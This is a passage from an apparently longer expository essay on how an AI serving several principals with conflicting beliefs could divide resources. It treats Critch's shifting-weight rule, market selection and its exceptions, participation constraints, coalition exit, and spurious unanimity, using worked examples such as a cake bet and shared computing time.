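The principal with a uniform prior starts with every rate equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. After 10,000 flips her forecasts are almost perfect, but she never recovers the weight she lost while learning. The ratio by which she trails a principal fixed on the true rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of flips, and reaches about 800 to 1 after a million flips. She overtakes the principal fixed on 50% soon after the hundredth flip, but needs about 23,000 flips to overtake the one fixed on 59%.

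The last principal does much better because she considered only two rates and one of them was right. Her likelihood is always at least half that of the principal who knows the rate.

Relative entropy penalizes overconfidence heavily. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a principal who says 99% loses weight about four times as fast as one who says 80%, although the first is off by 9 percentage points and the second by 10.

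Over short periods, luck matters too. With the 60% coin, the principal fixed on 50% has about an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 flips and almost no chance after 10,000.

### The market selection hypothesis

Economists have long asked whether markets reward accuracy in a similar way. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 argued that competition favours firms that behave as if they maximized profits, because other firms lose money and shrink. Alchian added that a firm only has to beat its actual rivals. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote his comparison with a race, where "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the idea to investors, suggesting that better forecasters accumulate wealth and pull prices towards their forecasts. The claim that markets move wealth to traders with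 more accurate beliefs is called the **market selection hypothesis**. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, say they coined the name.

In one simple market, traders' shares of wealth shift exactly as the principals' weights do. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes traders with logarithmic utility and equal patience, each of whom divides her investment among the possible outcomes in proportion to her own probabilities. Suppose two such traders have equal wealth and bet on the 60% coin, one believing the chance of heads is 60% and the other 50%. A claim that pays 1 if the coin lands heads then costs 0.55, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If the coin lands heads, the accurate trader's share of the wealth rises from 0.5 to $0.5 \times 0.6/0.55 \approx 0.545$, which is also the weight Critch's rule would give her.

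Blume and Easley (1992) assumed that all traders save the same fraction of their wealth. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarizes their result: traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their next outcome end up with all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the winners need not be the best forecasters. Sandroni let traders choose how much to save as well as what to bet on. In a market where traders could bet on every outcome, were equally patient, and included some with correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survived.

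Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto-optimal allocation, whether or not a market produces it. Their paper is about consumers, but the same mathematics applies to an AI that repeatedly divides something among its principals under a Pareto-optimal policy.

Suppose principal $i$ multiplies utility at time $t$ by $\beta_i^t$, where the discount factor $\beta_i$ is below 1 and higher for more patient people. Efficient division then requires

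$$\frac{u_A'(c_A)}{u_B'(c_B)} = \frac{w_B}{w_A}\left(\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}\right)^t \frac{L_B}{L_A},$$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are what Alice and Bob receive, and $u'$ is marginal utility. This is the older condition for sharing risk, applied to a long series of observations. If Alice predicts better and both are equally patient, the right-hand side falls towards zero. Her marginal utility can't fall to zero while the total amount to divide is limited, so Bob's must rise without bound, which means that his share shrinks to nothing.

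The argument requires a principal's marginal utility to grow without limit as the amount they receive approaches zero, as it does under $\ln x$ and $\sqrt{x}$. Apart from this condition, the principals' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, notes that they do affect how fast the weights shift, because less risk-averse people bet more on the same disagreement.

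Losing priority weight matters much less to principals who want the same thing, such as the two firms with a shared security system, because the one that loses weight still benefits from the other's better forecasts.

### Patience can beat accuracy

The efficiency condition gives each principal a survival index, $\ln\beta_i - I_i$. Any principal whose index is below the highest eventually receives almost nothing. Suppose the principal who knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time has a discount factor of 0.96, while the one who always believes it is 50% has a discount factor of 0.99.

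| Belief | Discount factor | $\ln\beta$ | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, correct | 0.96 | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |
| 50%, wrong | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |

The patient principal wins despite her mistake. To outlast her, the accurate one would need a discount factor above about 0.970.

This is consistent with the theorem about shifting weights. After 1,000 flips, the accurate principal's priority weight is about $e^{20}$ times the other's. But that weight multiplies his utility from the current cake, which is by then heavily discounted. The discounting favours the patient principal by a factor of about $e^{31}$, so with logarithmic utility she gets about 42,000 times as much cake as he does, although he has almost all the priority weight.

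The impatient principal may not object at first. With a discount factor of 0.96, he values a cake 100 periods away at less than 2% of a cake today, and would gladly trade it for a little more now. Principals who find the eventual division alarming could agree on a common discount factor, in which case the accuracy of their predictions would determine which of them keep their weight.

### When nobody is right

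If no principal has correct beliefs, the weight moves to the principal whose beliefs are closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. The AI may therefore come to rely on a mistaken forecast because the other principals' forecasts were worse.

Even when two principals are equally inaccurate, their weights do not settle at a stable split. Suppose a coin is fair, but Alice always predicts a 60% chance of heads and Bob always predicts 40%. Each head multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. Neither has a lasting advantage, but random runs of heads or tails produce larger and larger swings in their relative weight. If they start with equal weights, the chance that both have at least a tenth of the total is about 38% after 100 flips and only 4% after 10,000. In the long run, the AI spends nearly all its time favouring one of them almost completely,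 and occasionally switches to the other.

At the start, the average of their forecasts was 50%, which was exactly right. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the benefit of balancing opposite biases. An AI with shifting weights can lose this benefit even when two principals are equally accurate.

*The Market Organism*, a draft its authors call very incomplete, also reports that when there are more than three possible outcomes, a principal can tie for the highest survival index and still lose all her weight. This happens if her beliefs lie between those of the others on a logarithmic scale, because whichever way the observations drift, someone with more extreme beliefs does better.

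Copying whoever is ahead does not help. Massari shows that this can lead to ruin even without transaction costs, because the copier always changes sides too late. Suppose Carol copies the leader between Alice and Bob, and keeps her old forecast when they tie. Each change of leader then puts her behind by another factor of 1.5. In 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the lead changes about 40 times on average, and 40 changes would leave her roughly 11 million to 1 behind.

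She could instead average Alice's and Bob's forecasts, weighting each person by how well they have predicted so far. If she started with equal weights, she would never be more than 2 to 1 behind the better of the two. In general, Massari proves that with equal discount factors, a trader vanishes if and only if her beliefs are less accurate than a Bayesian average of all the traders' beliefs.

### Exceptions to market selection

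Market selection can fail if traders have no way to bet on what they disagree about. Economists call a market incomplete if it lacks assets for some outcomes. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that traders with wrong beliefs can survive in such markets, even if they are less patient than traders who know the truth. Several different sets of beliefs can lead a trader to make the same trades, so she does no worse for holding the wrong ones.

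An AI does not need an asset for every outcome, because its policy can depend on anything it observes. But a similar problem arises when principals disagree only about things the AI cannot observe, because they then keep their weights, however wrong one of them is.

Blume and Easley describe another failure in incomplete markets that does depend on trading. Overoptimistic traders may push the price of an asset so high that accurate traders sensibly spend more now and save less, and so eventually vanish. Principals of an AI with a Pareto-optimal policy don't make separate saving decisions at market prices, so this mechanism doesn't apply to them.

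Economic growth, on the other hand, can change the result even when the division is efficient. Hongjun Yan showed in 2008 that attitudes to risk then affect survival. Suppose multiplying someone's consumption by $k$ divides their marginal utility by $k^\gamma$, so that a higher $\gamma$ means more aversion to risk. Logarithmic utility has $\gamma = 1$. If the total grows at a steady rate $g$, the efficiency condition gives a survival index of

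$$\ln\beta_i - I_i - \gamma_i g.$$

Suppose the total grows by 2% with each flip of the 60% coin, and both principals are equally patient. The accurate one has $\gamma = 3$ and the one fixed on 50% has $\gamma = 1$. Leaving out the patience term they share, their indices are −0.06 and −0.04, so the inaccurate principal ends up with almost the whole total. The accurate principal's consumption still grows every year, but by only 1.3%, while the total grows by 2%. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, also finds that the less risk-averse survive in a growing economy, after adjusting risk aversion for people's habit of comparing themselves with others.

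This exception also applies to an AI whose output keeps growing. The accurate principal still gains priority weight, as the theorem implies, but her marginal utility falls so fast that the extra weight doesn't preserve her share.

Kogan and colleagues found in 2006 that a trader can vanish and still have a lasting effect on prices. According to *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019), this can happen in economies where people consume only at the end, if the vanishing traders are overconfident about assets that pay off in extremely unlikely events. An AI with shifting weights has no prices, but a principal with little weight can still control what it does after a rare event. Suppose a principal with 1% of the weight gave some disaster a probability of 10%, and everyone else gave it 0.01%. If the disaster happens, that principal's weight rises to 91%. The AI's plans for an emergency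 may therefore mostly reflect the wishes of the principal who thought the emergency most likely.

Massari's own exception requires a continuum of traders. An urn starts with one red and one white ball, and after each draw someone returns the ball and adds another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the urn before every draw and know the exact odds. Each unskilled trader believes in a single fixed probability of red, and every possible probability has a trader who believes in it. If everyone has $\gamma$ below 1, the unskilled group almost certainly ends up with all the wealth. Within that group, the wealth goes to those whose belief happens to match the long-run share of red, and prices still become accurate.

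A smaller example, adapted from Massari's, shows how a crowd can do this. Suppose 1,024 principals each predict a different sequence of ten coin flips with certainty, and one more principal knows that the coin is fair. All start with equal weights. After ten flips, one of the 1,024 has been right every time and has 99.9% of the weight. The principal who knew the coin was fair still has the 0.1% she started with, because the crowd's average prediction gave every sequence the same probability as hers did.

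An AI has a finite number of principals, so a principal who knows the odds will eventually outweigh everyone with a fixed wrong belief. But if the AI serves a million people, a lucky guesser could dominate its decisions for a long time. This can happen with or without trading, and it is a reason not to treat a high weight as proof of expertise.

The last exception comes from Jaroslav Borovička's work on recursive preferences. Someone with these preferences judges a plan by combining today's consumption with a single value for the uncertain future, so their dislike of risk can be separate from their dislike of ups and downs over time. Massari reports that market selection can fail under these preferences. Recursive preferences generally don't satisfy expected utility theory, which the theorem about shifting weights assumes, so principals who have them would need a different rule from the start.

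### Principals who learn

Most of these results compare principals with fixed beliefs, but principals can also learn. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesian learners with "no-regret" learners, which are algorithms from computer science that need no theory of how the world works. A learner's regret here is how far its log-wealth falls below what the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. A no-regret algorithm keeps its average regret per period close to zero in the long run.

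Prices cancel when we compare two traders' wealth, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{\text{Alice's wealth}}{\text{Bob's wealth}} = \text{Bob's regret} - \text{Alice's regret} + \text{a constant}.$$

If each trader bets in proportion to her beliefs, the same formula gives the principals' priority weights under Critch's rule, so the results apply directly to an AI. A principal keeps some weight only if her regret stays within a fixed distance of every other principal's.

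| Type of learner | How expected regret grows over $T$ observations |
|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities | Stays below a constant |
| Bayesian with a finite list of theories that includes the truth | Stays below a constant |
| Bayesian who starts with a continuous range of theories | In proportion to $\ln T$ |
| Good no-regret algorithm | At most in proportion to $\ln T$ |
| Bayesian whose finite list omits the truth | In proportion to $T$ |

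The principal with a uniform prior belongs in the third row, which is why she kept losing weight even as her forecasts became almost perfect. Easley and colleagues point out that learning from a uniform prior amounts to a standard no-regret algorithm. For a Bayesian with $d$ unknown quantities to estimate, the regret after $T$ observations is about $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln T$. When weights shift, a principal therefore loses weight by allowing for possibilities that turn out to be irrelevant. If she estimates five quantities when one would have been enough, her weight falls relative to that of a principal who estimates only the one, by a factor that grows with the square of the number of observations.

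A principal also loses priority if she rules out the truth. A Bayesian whose finite list of theories omits the true one settles on the closest wrong one, and her share of the wealth eventually shrinks to zero against any no-regret learner. This may take a long time if her error is small. If her probabilities are off by $\epsilon$, she can expect to keep at least half the wealth for a time of order at most $1/\epsilon^2$ against a rival whose regret stays constant, and at most $1/\epsilon^3$ against one whose regret grows logarithmically.

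Even a Bayesian who includes the right theory among her hypotheses can fail if she updates carelessly. Easley and colleagues considered a learner who is equally likely to give each new observation slightly too much or slightly too little weight. These errors average to zero, but the learner's beliefs never settle, and her regret grows in proportion to time.

The other danger is that the world may change. Suppose Alice always forecasts a 60% chance of heads and Bob always forecasts 40%, and the coin lands heads at Alice's rate for 1,000 flips and then at Bob's. By the time of the change, Alice's weight is about $e^{81}$ times Bob's. Bob needs another 1,000 flips to catch up, and until then the AI mostly serves Alice, even though her forecasts are now worse.

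A single Bayesian who considers both rates has the same problem. Easley and colleagues propose that after the update at time $t$, she should add $1/t^2$ to each theory's probability and then rescale. After 1,000 flips, the 40% theory would still have a probability of at least about one in a million, so it would need at most about 170 flips, on average, to catch up. With high probability, regret stays constant if the world never changes and grows only logarithmically if it changes a fixed number of times. If the true theory may not be on the list, they suggest running a no-regret algorithm alongside the Bayesian one and switching to it permanently if the Bayesian one falls too far behind.

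A similar floor under the AI's priority weights would change the agreement, because the AI would no longer fully settle the bets its principals wanted. But each principal can build the possibility of change into their own prior. If Bob had started with a theory in which the coin can switch from 60% to 40%, he would have kept much more of his weight during the first 1,000 flips, without any change to Critch's rule.

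## Keeping principals in the agreement after they lose weight

A principal whose predictions keep failing ends up with very little weight and so has little reason to stay. Bob valued the bet on the cake's colour at 27 when he agreed to it, but he expects nothing from it once the cake turns out to be red. Critch and Russell note that principals usually still share an environment with their AI, where they can act against it or without it.

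Economists call this problem limited commitment. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) studies villages where households help one another through bad harvests without a legally enforceable contract. A household with a good harvest could refuse to share it. A **participation constraint** addresses this by requiring that, after every possible history, each party expects at least as much from staying as from leaving. The agreement gives a party more in any situation where they would otherwise leave, and everyone knows this from the start.

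### The cake bet when either side can leave

Suppose that after seeing the colour, Alice or Bob could walk away with something worth 15. The robot can then no longer give Alice all of a red cake. The best it can do for her is to halve the cake with probability 3/4 and give her the whole with probability 1/4. Bob gets $0.75 \times 20 = 15$, just enough to keep him, and Alice gets $0.75 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 30 = 22.5$. A green cake reverses the roles. At the outset, each expects

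$$0.9 \times 22.5 + 0.1 \times 15 = 21.75,$$

which is less than 27 but still better than the 20 from halving every cake.

| Value of leaving | Winner gets | Loser gets | Each expects at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 5 | 25.25 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 | 23.5 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 15 | 21.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If Bob could not leave, a red cake would raise Alice's weight to 0.9. The robot will mix halving the cake with giving her all of it only if her weight is exactly 2/3. Bob's ability to leave therefore caps her effective weight at 2/3 and raises his from 0.1 to 1/3. The cap is the same for any fallback between 0 and 20, because the frontier is straight over that range.

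If Bob can still leave for 15 after the robot draws the lottery's random number, he will leave whenever the draw gives Alice the whole cake. The robot would then have to halve every cake, because that is the only one of the three options that gives both of them at least 15, and there would be no bet. A robot that could cut the cake anywhere would avoid this by giving Bob a smaller slice for certain.

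Both principals gain at the outset if they set a penalty for leaving. A penalty worth 5 would reduce the value of leaving to 10 and raise each principal's expected payoff to 23.5, and a penalty of 15 would restore the full bet. Ligon and colleagues allow for such penalties, including a reprimand from the village council. The principals of an AI might deposit money or computing power that they forfeit if they leave, although two states would have trouble finding someone to hold the deposit.

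The principals also have an incentive to improve their fallbacks, as they did under Nash's rule. If Bob alone improves his fallback from 15 to 18 before signing, he expects 0.3 more from the agreement and Alice expects 1.35 less. If both do it, each expects 20.7 instead of 21.75.

### Weights that follow outside options

Participation constraints can move the weights even if everyone has the same beliefs. In the earlier harvest example, Alice and Bob had logarithmic utility, and fixed equal weights gave each of them two sacks of flour a year, although one had harvested three and the other only one. But whoever has three must then give one away, and will do so only if future help is worth more than the extra sack. With a discount factor of $\beta$, equal sharing can last if

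$$\frac{\ln 2}{1-\beta} \ge \ln 3 + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\ln 3}{2}.$$

The left side is the value of two sacks a year forever. The right side is the value of keeping all three sacks now and living off one's own harvest afterwards. The condition holds if $\beta$ is at least about 0.74. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) derives the general condition for two people and shows that if equal sharing fails it, every other form of full insurance does too.

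Less patient people can still share part of the harvest. The table shows the best arrangement they can sustain in the long run.

| Discount factor | Good harvest: sacks kept | Bad harvest: sacks received in total | Weight of whoever had the good harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 2.59 | 1.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.67 | 2.30 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.74 or more | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

Nobody in this example has predicted anything badly. The weights move because a person with a full barn has more to gain by leaving.

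Ligon and colleagues prove a simple rule for how the weights move. Each situation has a range of relative weights that keeps both parties in the agreement. If last year's weights are within this year's range, they stay the same; if not, they move to the nearest end of the range. When a good harvest raises Alice's weight, it therefore stays up until a later year's range lies below it. If the two then have equal harvests, she may still get the larger share, as if Bob were repaying a loan. The prospect of this repayment makes her more willing to help him when her harvest is good.

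They tested the rule on data from three Indian villages. It explained how households' consumption responded to changes in their income, and it did better than a model in which everyone fully insures everyone else. It did worse at explaining who consumed most on average, since wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. This is some evidence that people sustain agreements of this kind, though the model assumes that households agree on the odds of a good harvest.

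### Combining the two kinds of shift

When beliefs differ too, the AI has to adjust the weights for accuracy and for the threat of exit. Let $W_B(h)$ be Bob's weight after history $h$, before the AI rescales the weights to add up to 1. After a new observation $o$, it becomes

$$W_B(h,o) = W_B(h)\,P_B(o \mid h) + m_B(h,o),$$

where $P_B(o \mid h)$ is the probability that Bob's beliefs gave to the observation. The top-up $m_B$ is zero if Bob would stay anyway, and otherwise it is just large enough to keep him. After a red cake, Alice's weight is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and Bob's would be 0.05. He needs half as much as Alice, so the top-up is 0.175, and rescaling gives 2/3 and 1/3.

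The top-up stays in Bob's weight from then on. So if the robot will divide more cakes, it can keep him in the agreement partly by promising him more of the later ones, which leaves more of today's cake for Alice.

Such promises complicate the AI's planning. By Bellman's principle, an AI following Critch's rule only had to look ahead at each step. An AI that did this here would break a promise as soon as it had served its purpose, and Bob, foreseeing this, would not have stayed. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) shows that the best plan in such problems does not satisfy the Bellman equation, but that a step-by-step method works again if the planner tracks one more variable. *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* (Cole and Kubler, 2011) describes this variable as a record of promises made to satisfy earlier constraints. In the cake example, the running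 weights are this record.

The original method works only when the frontier is curved everywhere. On a straight edge, a weight of 2/3 fits many different lotteries, so the robot can't determine from the weight which one it promised. Cole and Kubler extend the method to frontiers with straight edges, and Marimon and Werner (2021) extend it to problems with more than one solution, including those that use lotteries.

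### Inaccurate principals survive

With full commitment, a principal who predicts worse than an equally patient rival eventually gets almost nothing. If principals can leave, this no longer happens. *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability* (Beker and Espino, 2015) studies two people who have different beliefs and can each leave permanently to live on their own income. The efficient weights follow the relative likelihoods, as in Critch's rule, until one person's weight reaches the minimum that keeps them in the agreement, and it does not fall further. If both people have fixed beliefs that differ in a suitable way, the weights never stop fluctuating and both people survive, so the market selection hypothesis fails.

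In the earlier example of the 60% coin, one principal knows the rate and the other always believes it is 50%. If each would leave once their weight fell below 0.2, the inaccurate principal's weight averages a little over a third in the long run instead of shrinking toward zero.

A floor also helps the AI adapt if the world changes. When the coin switched from Alice's rate of 60% heads to Bob's 40% after 1,000 flips, Bob needed another 1,000 to catch up. If neither weight can fall below 0.2, Alice's weight is never more than four times Bob's, and Bob overtakes her about a dozen flips after the change, on average.

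Patience is not enough to keep principals in the agreement when they disagree about the odds. Full settlement of a long series of bets leaves the loser with almost nothing, and at some point even a very patient loser would rather leave. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, found that people who are patient enough end up sharing risk fully, but his model has no disagreement about the odds. Beker and Espino report that for a large class of differing beliefs, an efficient agreement between two people who can leave never matches the one they would reach if they couldn't. Tsyrennikov, in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Wealth Distribution and Asset Markets with Risk of Default*, likewise finds that when traders with different beliefs can default, the borrowing limits that prevent default are always active.

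Each principal decides whether to leave based on their own beliefs, which may be wrong. Someone who still expects to win the next bet will put up with a low weight for longer. But a principal may also want to leave an AI that is serving them well. In the earlier example of a shared security system, suppose firm A is right that 70% of attacks come by email, while firm B still believes it is 20%. When the system guards the email, B thinks it is getting only 2, though it is actually getting 7. If B thinks it could get 4 by leaving, the system has to guard the servers a third of the time to keep it. Both firms then actually get about 5.7, so the participation constraint leaves everyone worse off, including the principal it is meant to satisfy.

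The terms of exit also matter. *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity* (Cao, 2014) considers traders who can borrow only against an asset they own. If they default, they lose the asset but keep their future income and can trade again immediately. Every trader's consumption therefore stays above a fixed minimum, however wrong their beliefs. Because defaulters can return immediately, borrowing limits are tighter than in models where they lose access to the market. Similarly, an AI's principals could make larger bets if anyone who left had to stay out.

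An inaccurate trader who survives may own a lot or a little. In one of Cao's simulations, traders can buy the asset but not borrow against it, and the over-optimistic ones hold more and more of it as their buying drives up its price. When Cao lets them borrow, they end up with little financial wealth. The rise in price comes from trading, so it has no direct counterpart in an AI that only divides things up. But the effect of borrowing still applies, because a rule that limits how much principals can stake protects those who would otherwise have lost.

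By the principals' own beliefs, the cap on the cake bet lowers its value to each of them by 5.25. But if red and green are in fact equally likely, the full bet is worth 15 to each, the capped bet 18.75 and an even split 20. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, argue on these grounds that borrowing limits and other restrictions on trade can make people better off. They also prove that if everyone is equally patient, nobody's consumption dwindles to nothing under a division that is efficient given the true probabilities, whereas the full bets of Critch's rule eventually lead to that outcome. Whether a particular limit helps, however, depends on probabilities that perhaps nobody knows.

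### When several principals can leave together

Ligon and colleagues extend their rule to more than two households, but each household still compares staying in the agreement with living alone. Bold, in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, considers this inconsistent because it assumes that the whole group can coordinate while a smaller group that leaves cannot. She derives the best agreement that no subgroup would abandon. Under this agreement, when a person's constraint binds, the amount they receive depends on the past and on the current incomes of others whose constraints also bind.

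Suppose an AI divides 12 hours of computing time a day among Alice, Bob and Carol. Each values $x$ hours at $\ln x$, so each gets a share equal to their weight. Anyone who leaves alone gets 2 hours, while any two who leave together get 7 to share. Alice has predicted well and her weight has reached 0.8. If we ignore promises about later days, the constraints change the division as follows.

| Who can leave | Alice | Bob | Carol |
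|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Individuals | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Individuals and pairs | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Bob and Carol would each accept 2 hours to stay in the agreement if they could only leave separately, but by threatening to leave together they can demand 7 hours between them. Alice's weight then falls to 0.42, so she loses most of her reward for predicting well. Bob and Carol's threat works only if they would stay together after leaving. Here they would, because each gets 3.5 hours with the other and 2 alone.

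When principals can leave as a coalition, the core can also become empty after they have signed. If computing becomes cheaper and any pair could get 8 hours by leaving, only an equal split keeps everyone in. If any pair could get 9, no split does, because the three pairs' shares would have to add up to at least 27 and they always add up to 24. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the weights only divide the 12 hours. To hold the group together, the principals would need to have agreed beforehand on a penalty that takes at least an hour a day from a departing pair.

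## Whether agreement based on conflicting beliefs should count

The argument for shifting weights relies on both principals preferring the bet before they see the cake. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a similar agreement that is much harder to endorse. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who wins with probability $p$ expects $p - 5(1-p)$, so he should fight only if $p$ is above 5/6. If each is 90% sure of winning, each expects 0.4 and prefers to fight. But one of them will die, and their utilities will add to −4.

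A robot that followed Critch's rule for the two men, with equal initial weights, would arrange the duel, because it would score the duel at 0.4 and calling it off at 0.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term **spurious unanimity** for agreement on a choice that exists only because the parties disagree about both the facts and the values. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997, Mongin (2015) argued that a shared preference gives an outside observer no reason to endorse a choice unless the people also share their reasons for it. He assumed that everyone involved was rational and could defend their preferences, but objected that their reasons contradict one another.

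Blume and colleagues give the example of an ageing pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York. Suppose half the town wants to renovate it because they expect crowds of tourists, and the other half because they expect a more pleasant centre without crowds. Everyone votes for the renovation, knowing that half the town will regret it. If there were a hundred equal groups, each expecting a different result and harmed by any other, the vote would still be unanimous, although 99% of the town would end up worse off.

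### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, dropped that assumption. He required each individual and the group to satisfy the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who satisfies them acts on one set of probabilities and one utility function, and values an outcome equally whatever the state of the world. Mongin found that if the group also respects unanimous preferences, and its members' probabilities and utilities differ enough, the group's preferences must be those of a single member, a dictator. Under the Strong Pareto condition, even dictatorship is impossible, because the group must follow Bob's preference whenever Alice, the dictator, is indifferent.

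The cake bet shows where the conflict comes from. To respect every preference that Alice and Bob share, the robot has to maximize a weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. If the weights are equal and Alice and Bob are each 90% confident, their utilities count as follows.

| | If the cake is red | If the cake is green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility is multiplied by | 0.45 | 0.05 |
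| Bob's utility is multiplied by | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Suppose the robot instead had its own probability $q$ that the cake is red, and fixed weights $a$ for Alice and $b$ for Bob. The first row would then be $aq$ and $a(1-q)$, and the second $bq$ and $b(1-q)$. Alice's row fits only if $q = 0.9$ and Bob's only if $q = 0.1$, so no value of $q$ fits both unless one weight is zero, which makes the other person a dictator.

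Critch's rule respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must break one of Mongin's other conditions. It does so because the robot has no single probability and utility function over the states that Alice and Bob disagree about. We could describe the robot as giving red and green even odds and using the utility function $0.9U_A + 0.1U_B$ if the cake is red and $0.1U_A + 0.9U_B$ if it is green. Other odds would describe the same robot equally well if we rescaled the utilities to match, so its choices don't reveal how likely it considers a red cake.

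Principals who want a machine with one forecast and one goal must therefore accept that it will sometimes have to override a preference they all share.

### Tests that exclude bets

Some agreements between people who disagree are genuine. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades that look identical in an economic model. In one, someone who prefers apples swaps a banana for an apple with someone who prefers bananas. In the other, two people, each with a dollar, bet on whether the price of oil will exceed $100, because one puts the probability at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. The fruit swap doesn't require either person to be mistaken, but the bettors cannot both be right about the oil price.

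Their **no-betting Pareto** test approves a change from policy $g$ to policy $f$ if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone affected strictly prefers $f$, judging by their own beliefs. A person is affected unless they are indifferent between the two policies' outcomes in every state.
2. There is at least one set of probabilities under which all of them would prefer $f$ if they all believed it.

Alice does better with the cake bet than with an even split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob does only if it is below 1/3. No shared belief can meet both conditions, so the bet fails the test. The duel also fails, because for both men to gain, the first man's chance of winning would have to be above 5/6 and below 1/6 at the same time.

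A change can pass even if people disagree widely. In another of their examples, Agnes needs $1 million to start a company that will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at only 30%, but that is enough for him to supply the money in return for half the profit. The deal lets them share a risk, and both would also accept it if they agreed on 90%, so their disagreement isn't what makes it attractive.

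Gilboa and colleagues also prove that the second condition is equivalent to a test using weighted sums. Some shared belief supports the change if and only if, for every way of weighting the people affected, the new policy has a higher weighted sum in at least one state. The cake bet fails this test at equal weights, because it scores 15 whatever the colour and an even split scores 20. To apply the condition, an auditor needs to know the principals' utilities but not their beliefs.

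The test has a loophole because the shared belief can be one that nobody holds. Suppose Alice and Bob both think it impossible that the baker will deliver a second cake. They add a clause to the bet that gives each of them a whole cake if he does, and compare this with a policy that halves the first cake and throws away any second one. If red, green and a second cake had probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the bet would be worth 22.5 to each of them and the alternative 20. The bet now passes, although the clause changes nothing that either of them expects to happen. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their test is sensitive to such additions, but they are reluctant to exclude beliefs that nobody holds, arguing that if some of the parties must be wrong, all of them might be.

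Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, **unanimity Pareto**. Everyone affected must gain according to each principal's beliefs, not just their own. This closes the loophole, because an event that all the principals consider impossible no longer helps an agreement pass. It also stops principals from signing an agreement that they think will harm someone else. Suppose Ada will have to work 16 hours a day for three years to make her company succeed. She thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile because she puts the chance of success at 90%. Her investor, Babbage, puts it at 30%. He expects to profit, but he doesn't think the sacrifice is worthwhile for Ada, so their agreement fails the test.

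| Test | Beliefs under which everyone must gain | Cake bet instead of an even split | Agnes and Barry | Ada and Babbage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto | Each person's own | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No-betting Pareto | Each person's own, and at least one shared belief | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Unanimity Pareto | Every principal's, applied to everyone | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The stricter test requires an auditor to know what everyone believes, but it is more consistent over a series of changes. Gayer and colleagues show that two changes can each pass the no-betting test even though the combined change is spurious. This problem is limited if each step only redistributes a fixed total, because a series of approved steps then cannot lead from a position without risk to a bet.

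Neither test requires principals who have already agreed to the cake bet to abandon it. By their own beliefs, no alternative to the bet is better for both of them, so they can keep it, just as they could have kept the even split. Under a third proposal, by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong (2014), the bet is inefficient. As Gilboa and colleagues describe this **belief-neutral** criterion, it treats every weighted average of the parties' beliefs as reasonable. A policy is inefficient if, under each reasonable belief, some alternative would be at least as good for everyone and better for somebody. It is efficient if there is no such alternative under any reasonable belief, and unclassified otherwise.

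For Alice and Bob, any probability of red from 10% to 90% is reasonable. At 90%, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and halve it otherwise, which would be worth 27 to her and 6 to him. For every reasonable belief, some policy of this kind beats the bet, so the bet is inefficient. Halving every cake is efficient, because no policy improves on it for both of them under any shared belief. The better alternative to an inefficient policy can differ from one belief to the next, so the criterion may rule out a policy without determining what should replace it.

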